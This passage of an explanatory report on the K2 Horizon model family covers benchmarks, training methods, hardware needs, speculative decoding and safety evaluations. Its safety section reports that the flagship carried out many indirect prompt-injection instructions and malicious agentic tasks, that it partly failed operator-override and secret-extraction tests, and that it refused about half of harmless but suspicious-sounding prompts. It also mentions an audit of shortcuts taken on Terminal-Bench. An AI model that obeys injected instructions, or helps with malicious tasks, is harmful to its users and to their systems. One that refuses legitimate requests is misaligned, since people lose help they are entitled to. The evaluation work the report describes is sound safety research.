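| MBPP | 91.0 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 53.2 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| IFEval (average) | 89.9 | 89.9 | 80.4 | 43.1 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

Neither the base nor the post-trained version of Qwen3.5 is a fair comparison for the K2 Horizon models at the end of mid-training. The K2 Horizon models had already been trained on conversations and agentic trajectories, which gave them an advantage over the base models, but they had not yet gone through the post-training that the finished Qwen3.5 models had.

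On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the 7B's lead over the finished Qwen3.5 9B is misleading. It leads that model by almost 11 points but the base version by less than two, so most of the gap comes from the finished Qwen model doing worse than its own base version.

The 7B's deficit on MMLU is more informative because missing post-training can't explain it. Both versions of Qwen3.5 9B beat the 7B by at least four points, and both versions of Qwen3.5 4B beat the 3.7B by a similar margin. This weakness in general knowledge is easy to miss because the K2 Team's main tables for the finished small models do not include MMLU.

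Post-training may also have made the 3.7B worse at science. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 73.3% after mid-training to 68.9% after post-training. The K2 Team changed the test procedure between the two tests, but Qwen3.5 4B's score rose from 74.6% to 77.1% with the change, so the new procedure probably didn't cause the drop.

### The 0.9B's results

The finished version of the 0.9B model competes with two models of about the same size, including MiniCPM5 from the Chinese developer OpenBMB, and with a third that is twice as large.

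| Test | K2 Horizon 0.9B | MiniCPM5 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 65.2 | 16.5 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+ | 68.0 | 60.6 | 35.4 | 67.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 |
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 43.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 54.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

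In mathematics and programming, the 0.9B model beats even the larger Qwen3.5 2B. MBZUAI's claim that it is also the best of its size in reasoning and tool use has less support. It leads the other two small models by less than three points on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, and its 27.3% on GPQA Diamond is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

The 0.9B's large leads over Qwen3.5 0.8B are a poor measure of progress. Qwen3.5 0.8B scores well below chance on GPQA Diamond, though its base version scored 27.6% in the earlier comparison, so the finished version probably often fails to give a usable answer. It also has only about two thirds of the 0.9B's backbone parameters, although the 0.9B still trailed it by nine points on MMLU after mid-training. MiniCPM5 is a better reference point, and the 0.9B leads it by 8 points on AIME and 15 on HumanEval+.

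### How IFM trained the 0.9B

IFM pre-trained the 0.9B model on 5.03 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of what it used for the 3.7B. The two models had about the same amount of data relative to their size, with 5,700 tokens per backbone parameter for the 0.9B and 5,800 for the 3.7B.

The smaller vocabulary also affected mid-training. It splits text into more tokens, so documents that fit into 32K tokens for the larger models would have been cut off at that length. IFM therefore used a 40K context in the first main stage and 128K in the second. According to its launch page, *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, the model reaches 128K with YaRN, which rescales the rotations in its positional embedding.

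Reinforcement learning then ran into trouble. When IFM applied its mathematics recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint, the model's entropy collapsed and its performance fell. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If one token has nearly all the probability, $H$ is close to zero and repeated attempts at a problem come out almost the same. IFM's reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts, so it then has little to learn from.

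IFM solved this by alternating between mathematics and code, starting with mathematics and training on each twice. Mathematics scores started to improve again after the first coding stage. The K2 Team does not explain why, but programming tasks may have restored some variety by rewarding different kinds of answers.

From the last coding checkpoint, IFM trained one specialist in instruction following and another in science and technical subjects. It combined them by task arithmetic, which adds up the changes that each specialist made to the weights:

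$$W = W_0 + \sum_i a_i\,(W_i - W_0)$$

$W_0$ is the common starting point, $W_i$ is specialist $i$, and $a_i$ sets how much of its change to keep.

The last step replaced the supervised fine-tuning that the other five models received. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the small model writes an answer, and a teacher for that subject calculates which tokens it would have preferred at each position. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

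$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In supervised fine-tuning, the student sees only text that the teacher wrote. Here it also gets guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, which matters more for a small model because it makes more of them.

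IFM's launch page lists teachers for mathematics and code, technical subjects, and instruction following. These areas match the stages of reinforcement learning, so the teachers were probably specialist versions of the 0.9B itself. Post-training the 0.9B took 3.6 days, compared with about two weeks for the 7B, and raised its AIME 2026 score from 12.3% to 48.5%.

### Why the 3.7B and 7B repeated themselves

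The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to "doom loops", in which a model repeats the same passage until it runs out of space. In an agentic task, one such loop can stall the whole attempt.

The K2 Team doesn't explain the cause in detail, but Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a plausible account based on the company's own small models. When a model is uncertain about the next step, it defaults to words that are common in its training data, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which can restart the same line of thought. Each repetition makes the next more likely, until the model assigns almost no probability to anything else. Long tasks give these loops more chances to start, and small models are more often uncertain.

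Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) changes the model's choice at the point where a loop begins. Liquid AI's version works as follows:

1. The model answers difficult prompts, and software looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
2. The software finds the first token of the first repeat and marks it as rejected.
3. It selects up to 20 other tokens that the model itself considered likely at that position.
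4. Training raises the scores of these alternatives relative to the rejected token, while a penalty holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores.

Offering several alternatives keeps the model from replacing one overused word with another. Liquid AI stopped training once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of examples, because longer training damaged the model and often created new loops.

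The share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5 4B when that model always chose its most likely token. The K2 Team used pairs taken from its own models' loops and reports that FTPO "almost entirely" removed runaway answers without affecting standard benchmark scores, but it gives no rates.

Liquid AI found that Qwen3.5 4B scored markedly higher once it stopped looping, so part of the 3.7B's lead over it on long tasks may come from the treatment against looping, which Qwen3.5 4B had not had. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, since Qwen3.5 4B gained most when its tokens were chosen with little randomness.

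### Which scores come from the later checkpoints

Only the 3.7B and 7B scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Humanity's Last Exam come from checkpoints after FTPO. For the 7B, the K2 Team's November figures can be set against those on IFM's launch page:

| Test | September | November | November score after FTPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.1 | 44.6 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.6 | 19.5 | Yes |
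| HMMT February 2026 | 73.3 | 77.8 | No |
| SciCode | 31.6 | 33.6 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.6 | 72.4 | No |

The 5.5-point gain on Terminal-Bench is the largest, as expected if FTPO prevents stalled attempts. But the HMMT score rose by almost as much without FTPO. The K2 Team also reports 39.1% for the 7B in a separate test with a 64K context, whereas the 44.6% comes from runs with 256K. If the September score came from the shorter setting, the longer context could explain some of the gain.

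### Tests by outside users

There is little outside evidence, and most of it concerns the September versions. *k2 horizon local models tested*, a blog post from MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, covers the 0.9B, 7B and 32B. All three struggled to write a program from scratch. They handled major languages well but did badly on languages with little available text, which is consistent with how little of that text was in the training data. MindStudio advised against using them yet for coding or multilingual work in production.

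Tool calls also failed for all three models when MindStudio ran them through vLLM. The fault may be in the software that reads the calls rather than in the models, but it would have kept early users from getting the agentic performance that IFM advertised. A single programming task is weak evidence against benchmarks with hundreds of problems, but it suggests that good scores on repairing existing code may not carry over to writing new programs.

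A Hugging Face user who published compressed copies of the 7B, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, saw no runaway answers in testing. The user's notes are not very reliable, since the user wrongly attributes MoVA to the 7B. But according to the notes, the original file was labeled as checkpoint 2,500, which matches the last step of supervised fine-tuning. The September download was therefore probably the version from before FTPO, and people who still use it may see more loops than those with the later checkpoint.

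## What does it take to run the models, and how is generation sped up?

At full precision, the flagship needs a server with eight data-centre GPUs. A compressed version of the 0.9B model needs only about half a gigabyte of memory for its weights, although long answers take considerably more. Uno, IFM's add-on for faster generation, roughly doubles the 7B model's speed for a single user, less than the threefold gain MBZUAI announced.

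### Memory for weights and context

Besides the weights, a model needs memory for its cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Each of the flagship's 61 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers of two bytes:

$$61 \times 2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 249{,}856 \text{ bytes}$$

That is about 0.25 MB per token, or 131 GB for one conversation that fills the 512K context. The table gives the same calculation for all six models.

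| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Cache per token | Cache at full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | 758 GB | 230 GB | 0.25 MB | 131 GB |
| 36B-A4B | 75 GB | 19 GB | 0.20 MB | 103 GB |
| 32B | 70 GB | 17 GB | 0.26 MB | 137 GB |
| 7B | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 0.15 MB | 77 GB |
| 3.7B | 10 GB | 2.5 GB | 0.15 MB | 77 GB |
| 0.9B | 2.2 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.06 MB | 7.5 GB |

The flagship's 4-bit figure is the size of IFM's own build. The other 4-bit figures are estimates based on exactly half a byte per parameter, and real files are somewhat larger because some parts stay at higher precision.

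An NVIDIA H200 has 141 GB of memory. The SGLang guide uses one H200 for each of the three smallest models, two for the 32B or the 36B-A4B, and eight for the flagship. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves at most 370 GB after the flagship's weights are loaded. That is enough for two conversations at full length, or about 11 at the 128K limit in IFM's sample commands.

The cache also slows generation, because the chip rereads it for every new token. For a single request, the flagship reads 47 GiB of weights per token, less than the dense 32B's 62 GiB. By the K2 Team's figures, the flagship's cache becomes larger than those 47 GiB at about 200,000 tokens. The 36B-A4B's cache exceeds the weights it reads per token at 54,000 tokens, so the model loses much of its speed advantage on long documents. IFM's compressed builds shrink only the weights, and the team is still working on compressing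 the cache.

### What compression costs

IFM offers the flagship in FP8, at 391 GB, and in NVFP4, at 230 GB. Both versions compress only the routed experts, which hold 97% of the parameters. When the K2 Team also applied FP8 to attention and the dense layers, the model shrank by only 6 GiB more, and its average score on three tests fell by 0.9 points.

A server running the FP8 version has to place whole experts on different chips instead of splitting each expert across chips, as IFM warns on the download page. Each scaling factor covers a block 128 numbers wide, so an expert's width of 1,792 makes 14 blocks, which don't divide evenly among four or eight chips.

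NVFP4 also rounds the numbers that pass through the experts, using a scale that IFM set in advance from sample text. An expert that the router rarely chooses would receive too little of that text, so unusually large values could later be cut off. IFM avoided this by sending every sample token through all 192 experts.

On seven short tests, the flagship averaged 91.7% at full precision, 91.8% in FP8 and 91.2% in NVFP4. The K2 Team attributes the loss in NVFP4 to rounding those intermediate numbers to 4 bits, since the loss disappeared when they kept 8 or 16 bits. But the comparison used single runs, and the 16-bit variant scored 0.75 points above the uncompressed model, so random variation may be as large as the effect. The team gives no agentic scores for the compressed flagship.

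The GGUF builds for personal computers come in several levels of compression. The scores below are percentages averaged over a similar set of tests.

| Model | 16-bit original | 8-bit | 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36B-A4B | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

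The smaller models lose more. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits is still the better choice. The 4-bit 7B outscores the full-precision 3.7B while using about half the memory. None of these tests covers long contexts, where rounding errors might matter more.

### Phones and watches

MBZUAI says the 7B fits on a phone, and its weights do. At 4 bits they take about 4.5 GB, and high-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of memory. But IFM recommends high reasoning effort and room for at least 32,768 output tokens, which would add 4.8 GB of cache. Speed is a bigger problem, because the phone would have to read about 4 GB of weights for each token. If its memory delivers 70 GB per second, it can generate at most 17 or 18 tokens per second, and a 32,768-token answer would take about half an hour.

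The 0.9B is a more realistic phone model. A watch typically has 1 to 2 GB of memory, which might fit the weights and a short conversation, but a 32,768-token answer would need 2.4 GB in total. In the SGLang guide's tests of the September version, 6.9% of the 0.9B's answers to school mathematics problems reached the 32,768-token limit. The 4-bit version also loses five points of accuracy. The K2 Team reports no speed for any phone or watch, so the launch claims about these devices remain untested.

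In the one desktop result the team reports, the 4-bit 36B-A4B generated 59.6 tokens per second on an Apple Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, with peak memory use of 26.5 GB. This is fast enough for interactive use, and the model lost no accuracy in the 4-bit GGUF tests, so it may be the most practical in the family for a well-equipped personal machine.

### Software and hosting

At launch, IFM's GGUF files for the 7B came only at 16 bits and needed IFM's own version of llama.cpp. Hugging Face users posted 4-bit copies within days, and IFM released its own compressed files by November. In early December, users still had to install SGLang from source to run K2 Horizon with it. SGLang's guide covers only the 16-bit models on H200 chips, and most optional settings, including those for splitting the work differently across chips, are unverified.

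Users must also turn on a separate tool-call parser before SGLang can pass a model's tool calls to other software. The guide reports that the parser was checked on all six models. The parser is optional in vLLM, where MindStudio saw tool calls fail.

MBZUAI named Compass, Cerebras, AWS and Nebius as hosting partners at launch, but Artificial Analysis lists only one API provider for the flagship. The model directory LLM Reference listed no prices four days after the launch, and ApX shows $0.00 for both input and output, which probably means it has no data.

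### How Uno drafts and checks tokens

In ordinary generation, each pass through the model produces one token. The chip spends most of that pass reading weights and cache from memory, while many of its processors sit idle. Checking several proposed tokens in one pass takes little longer than generating one, because the chip reads the weights only once.

Speculative decoding exploits this. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together, as LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) explains. Uno works in a similar way but has no separate draft model. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, instead add a small adapter to each weight matrix of the main model:

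$$W = W_{\text{base}} + 2\,UD$$

$U$ and $D$ are two narrow matrices, with an inner dimension of 128. Across the 7B they add about 0.35 billion parameters, or 4% of the total. Generation then alternates between two passes:

1. The software places random tokens after the last real one. In one pass, the model turns them into a draft of the next few tokens. This is a one-step form of diffusion, a method that generates data by removing noise. The adapter is active only at the random positions, so the first drafted token comes from the ordinary model and needs no check.
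2. In the next pass, the ordinary model, without the adapter, calculates its own probabilities for the drafted tokens. The software accepts or rejects them in order and stops at the first rejection.

Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary model's probability for a drafted token $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the draft gave it. The software accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

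After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had underrated, in proportion to $p(x) - q(x)$.

Suppose the text so far is "In winter the lake", each word is one token, and Uno drafts "freezes over and people". "Freezes" stands automatically. For "over", the ordinary model's probability is 0.8 and the draft's was 0.7, so the software keeps it. For the third word, the probabilities are as follows:

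| Third word | Ordinary model ($p$) | Draft ($q$) | Drafted and accepted | Chosen after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| so | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft gave "and" too high a probability, so the software accepts it only half the time. If it rejects the word, it picks "so" with probability two thirds or "but" with probability one third. It also discards "people", which the draft proposed to follow "and". The two passes have then produced three tokens, such as "freezes over so". If the software had accepted all four, the second pass would have supplied a fifth. If it had rejected "over", the two passes would have produced only two tokens, with no gain.

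The last column of the table matches the first column of probabilities exactly. IFM calls Uno lossless because a bad draft wastes time but does not change how likely the model is to write any given text. Rounding can still cause small differences. IFM's September scores on SWE-bench Verified, 70.6% for the plain 7B and 70.1% with Uno, are consistent with this.

### Training the adapter

IFM trains the adapter by distillation, with the finished model, now frozen, as the teacher. The software splits a real text into blocks and replaces each block with random tokens. The teacher predicts every token from the true text before it. The adapter has to produce the same probabilities from the random tokens and the text before the block.

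The chance that the software accepts a drafted token is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

In the example, the overlap for the third word is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 70%. The main part of the training loss directly measures the distance between the two sets, so reducing it allows longer drafts to be accepted. For the 7B, training used 7 billion tokens and took about 60 hours on 64 H200s, or 3,840 chip-hours, which is well under 1% of the estimate for the model's pre-training.

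The adapter also sped up reinforcement learning, where models spend much of the time generating attempts. Sahoo and colleagues report that Uno made this training up to 40% faster for mathematics and code, but helped less with search and tool use, where waiting for tools takes up most of the time. Although the adapter stayed frozen while the model changed, the number of tokens per pass fell by only 6%.

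### Measured speeds

| Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second with Uno | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 405 | 2.2× |
| 7B | 64 | 5,255 | 1.5× |
| 0.9B | 1 | 681 | 1.2× |
| 0.9B | 64 | 11,848 | 1.2× |

These speeds come from one H200 with 1,024 random input tokens and 8,192 output tokens. The K2 Team first measured how many tokens per pass Uno produced on real benchmarks, then set the speed test to use that average. The method keeps a model from looking fast just because it writes short answers, but it doesn't measure speed on actual tasks or on the very long contexts of agentic work.

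For a single request, the 7B produces an average of 2.7 tokens per pass. The K2 Team reports averages of 4.2 on GPQA Diamond, 3.4 on the short programs in HumanEval, 3.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on AIME 2026. IFM's September page lists nearly the same overall average but only 2.7 on GPQA Diamond and 2.8 on AIME 2026, so the ranking of tasks is uncertain. The 0.9B produces fewer tokens per pass, averaging between 1.5 and 1.8 on most tasks in both the technical report and IFM's *K2-Horizon-0.9B-Uno* (2026).

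The technical report's speedup of "up to 2.2×" is the figure to use, though it applies only to the 7B with a single request. MBZUAI's launch figure was "roughly 3X", and the Uno paper's abstract gives "up to 3×". The paper's main results are lower, at 2.2× for the 7B and 2.5× for a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each with one request at a time. The figure of three may come from rounding up 2.7 tokens per pass, but tokens per pass overstates the speedup because drafting and checking add work.

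IFM has published Uno adapters only for the 7B and the 0.9B, although the K2 Team's introduction describes the adapters as "distilled from each model". They work with the 16-bit models, so there is no ready-made adapter for someone running a 4-bit 0.9B on a phone. Users also need software that can switch the adapter on and off within a pass and check the drafts. According to s-sahoo's *uno-qwen3-8B*, loading the Qwen version through the Transformers library in the ordinary way does not provide this.

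### Uno and separate draft models

Sahoo and colleagues compared Uno on Qwen3-8B with two draft-model methods, EAGLE-3 and DFlash. EAGLE-3's draft model generates one token at a time, while DFlash's generates a whole block at once.

| Method | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, full load | Added parameters | Peak memory, full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uno | 445 | 5,733 | 0.35 billion | 122 GiB |
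| DFlash | 370 | 5,351 | 1.05 billion | 130 GiB |
| EAGLE-3 | 284 | 4,944 | 0.40 billion | 130 GiB |

Uno is 20% faster than DFlash for one request but only 7% faster at full load. It also uses less memory because drafting and checking share one cache. The comparison is reasonably careful, since Uno's developers searched for the best settings for each method, but they were testing their own method and did not repeat the comparison on K2 Horizon.

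Models that generate text by diffusion alone can be faster for a single user. Google's DiffusionGemma reached 836 tokens per second in the K2 Team's test, twice the speed of the 7B with Uno. But it solved only 14.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 44.6% for the 7B, and at full load it was less than a quarter as fast as the 7B with Uno.

### Routing between models

At launch, MBZUAI also announced "dynamic model routing", which "directs tasks to the most cost-effective model". This would be a separate system that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to the flagship. It is unrelated to the routers inside the mixture-of-experts models.

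MBZUAI did not explain how the system judges a task's difficulty or how much money it saves. The technical report has no section on the system, and the code inventory lists no repository for it. The models' shared interface would make such a system easier to build, but developers currently have to write and test one themselves.

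## What do the safety tests show?

K2 Horizon's flagship refused nearly all openly harmful requests in chat, but as an agent with access to tools, it gave usable help with 106 of 254 malicious tasks. Although IFM designed the models mainly for agentic tasks, the K2 Team concludes that its results do not support using a model of any size in the family unattended or with broad permissions.

### The chat tests

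The chat tests consist of 88 English tasks with up to 200 prompts each, for a total of 16,458 prompts. Some prompts directly request harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, written to get around a model's safeguards. The rest test for bias, false statements and flattery, or contain harmless requests that a model should answer. The K2 Team gave the same prompts to all six K2 Horizon models, K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

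OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged each final answer, but not the reasoning before it. On refusal tasks, the judge identified any harmful content in the answer before comparing it with the request. This order keeps the judge from mistaking a refusal for a harmful answer because the question was shocking, or a harmful answer for a safe one because it began with a disclaimer.

Each task has a score from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The flagship averages 0.901, the 36B-A4B 0.895 and the 32B 0.885. The team shows the smaller models' overall results only in a chart. On general harmful requests, scores range from 0.976 for the flagship to 0.873 for the 0.9B. The 7B resists jailbreaks almost as well as the flagship. The two smallest models fall furthest behind on tasks that require judgement, such as recognising a physical danger or contradicting a user who is wrong.

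K2-V2 also averages 0.901, but the two models reach that figure in different ways:

| Area | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.800 | 0.637 |

K2 Horizon is more helpful than its predecessor and easier to misuse. It still refuses too much, declining about half the prompts in two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious. Among directly harmful requests, it does worst on those for help with cyberattacks, scoring 0.760. It scores 0.705 on a test of prompts that try to override the operator's instructions, and 0.735 on Gandalf, in which the user tries to extract a secret. These weaknesses hardly change with model size, so the K2 Team attributes them to the training recipe and expects one fix could help the whole family.

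Kimi K3 is better than the flagship at answering harmless requests, avoiding bias, and handling cybersecurity and privacy. The flagship is slightly better at refusing direct requests for harm, and it beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash overall. The team acknowledges that all the scores are probably too favourable, because it tried each prompt only once on each model, while a real attacker can rephrase a request until something works.

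Four more tests concern the United Arab Emirates. The flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests about Emirati targets such as government bodies, the royal family and critical infrastructure, compared with 96% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is a good result only if the test separates attacks from legitimate criticism. The flagship declined to answer 12% of leading questions about controversial Emirati subjects and gave a fully neutral answer to 71%, while K2-V2 declined 29.5%.

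### The agentic tests

For the agentic tests, the K2 Team adapted 311 tasks from five existing benchmarks. In 194 of them, the user openly asks for something harmful. Another 40 test indirect prompt injection, in which the user's request is innocent but a web page, file or tool result contains hostile instructions. In 20 more, the user works towards a harmful goal over several plausible steps. The remaining 57 tasks are harmless.

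Every model worked through the same agent program, OpenCode, in a sandbox that could reach only the model. Each task ran once. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much older model than the chat judge, read the full record of each attempt and rated the help from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 or 1 means the model gave nothing beyond general information, 2 means it gave incomplete but usable help, and 3 means it largely or fully completed the request. People, rather than GPT-4o, graded the tasks that involved gradual escalation.

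| Result (% of tasks) | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help, direct requests | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| No usable help, prompt injection | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| No usable help, gradual escalation | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| No usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Full refusal, all malicious tasks | 46.9 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.6 |
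| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GLM-5.2 is clearly the safest of the four. K2 Horizon trails Kimi K3 by 18 tasks, a gap that could partly be chance, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by one. The team warns against ranking the models on gradual escalation, because those grades depended little on which model was tested.

The prompt injection results are the most worrying for ordinary users, because the victim has done nothing wrong. The flagship fully refused only one of the 40 injected instructions and largely or fully carried out 22. An agent that reads e-mail or browses the web constantly processes text from strangers, which may contain such instructions.

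Some of the flagship's results were also safe only because it failed at the task. It gave no usable help on 148 malicious tasks but fully refused only 119 of them. On the other 29, it gave vague information or tried and failed. A more capable model with the same tendency to refuse would do more harm.

The next table shows how often each size gave no usable help with direct requests. A dash marks results that the team shows only in a chart.

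| Type of task (%) | 375B | 36B-A4B | 32B | 7B | 3.7B | 0.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful everyday requests | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | – |
| Harmful tool use | 80–85 | 80–85 | 80–85 | 80–85 | 80–85 | 60.0 |
| Writing malicious code | 75.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Running malicious code | 23.1 | – | 30.8 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Malicious work with files | 50.0 | Under 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 |
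| Malicious web tasks (SafeArena) | 65.0 | – | 45.0 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent tasks | – | – | 81.8 | 45.5 | 72.7 | – |

The task groups are small, so a single task changes the score for running malicious code by nearly eight points. Even so, making the models larger clearly does not solve the problem. The 0.9B model probably scored 90% on web tasks because it could not operate the browser. The 32B model scored 59.1% across all malicious tasks, roughly the same as the flagship, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones, so part of its apparent safety also comes from a lack of skill.

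The K2 Team calls the underlying fault "shallow safety", meaning that the models recognise the vocabulary of an attack better than they recognise a harmful action. The flagship does nearly as well as GLM-5.2 when a request is openly harmful and in plain language, but it often goes ahead when the harm lies in commands or file operations. The same explanation fits the chat results, where the flagship refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

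The team considers the three largest models suitable for chat if the operator tests them for the intended use and adds outside safeguards. It advises against using the 3.7B and 0.9B for questions of physical safety or fact, and gives no separate advice for the 7B. For agentic work, it recommends that a person approve important actions and that operators restrict the models' access to files and code execution.

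### Safety training and untested risks

IFM documented only a small amount of safety training data. Two NVIDIA safety datasets supplied 175,491 of the 16.6 million examples that IFM accepted from public fine-tuning collections, or about 1%. The fine-tuning data from K2-V2, which IFM reused as pre-training text, also includes safety conversations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the answers in the K2-V2 data, so K2 Horizon may have learned some of that model's refusal behavior.

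None of the flagship's five reinforcement learning specialists was trained for safety, and the agentic ones earned rewards by completing tasks. A model trained this way could easily learn to refuse harmful requests in conversation but carry them out when it has access to a terminal, although the K2 Team did not test this explanation.

The team did not test for three serious risks: deception, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyberattack tests measure whether a model will help with an attack, not how much damage it could do. The audit of shortcuts on Terminal-Bench is the closest thing to a test of deception, but it covers only one kind of cheating.

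Users of the flagship also had to wait for the safety results. MBZUAI included a safety evaluation when it announced K2 Think V2 in January, but IFM's September download page for the flagship listed 18 capability measures and no safety results. Ten weeks passed before the K2 Team published its advice against leaving the flagship unattended, and anyone who relied on the download page could have set it up as an agent in the meantime.

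### The dispute over open weights

The main objection to releasing weights is that the developer loses control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one monitors its use. The report also recognises that open weights benefit research and organisations with little money.

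In IFM's chat tests, the K2 Team assumed an attacker who types into an ordinary chat window, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The flagship's score of 0.976 on harmful requests applies to the model as IFM released it, and is weak evidence of how it would behave after an attacker modified it.

A developer can test for this before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and they judged that it added little to the dangers of existing open models. The K2 Team's safety evaluation includes no comparable test.

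K2 Horizon nevertheless probably adds little danger, because anyone who wants an open model for harmful purposes can already download stronger ones, including Kimi K3 and the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. IFM's intermediate checkpoints, some from before the final training stages, don't add much either, because fine-tuning away a finished model's refusals takes little compute.

The best safety argument for publishing the data as well is that outsiders can find and remove the sources of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the pre-training data for models about the size of K2 Horizon's 7B. The resulting models showed little knowledge of the subject, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. This kind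 of safeguard is much harder to remove than a trained refusal.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data can protect only future K2 Horizon models, because the released ones have already learned from it. A filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine can find such information itself. The K2 Team lists filters on its web text for language, web addresses, quality, duplicates and personal information, but none for weapons-related knowledge. A research group could add one and retrain the 0.9B model on a single server.

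The K2 Team tested safety only on finished models, but outsiders could also run the 311 agentic tasks on successive checkpoints to find out when the models start following injected instructions. If the change came in mid-training or post-training, researchers could identify the stage but not the examples responsible, because IFM has not published the data from those stages. Openness therefore helps least with the agentic failures, the models' most serious safety problem.

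### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere who place a model on the EU market. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, more than a year before IFM released K2 Horizon. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Five of the six K2 Horizon models exceed that threshold, but the 0.9B took about 3 × 10²² operations and may fall outside the rules.

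The Act imposes stricter duties on models with systemic risk, and Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The flagship took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ and the dense 32B about 4.7 × 10²⁴, by the estimate used for pre-training with the later stages added. This estimate leaves out the generation of synthetic data, which the Act counts, and the attention computation on long texts. A generous allowance for both brings the 32B to about 7 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of business users, but that is unlikely because K2 Horizon trails well behind the leading models.

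All six models are therefore probably outside the systemic-risk class. If so, IFM has no duty under the rules for that class to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, or report serious incidents. The Act did not require it to test whether the models would help users with weapons, or to publish safety results at launch.

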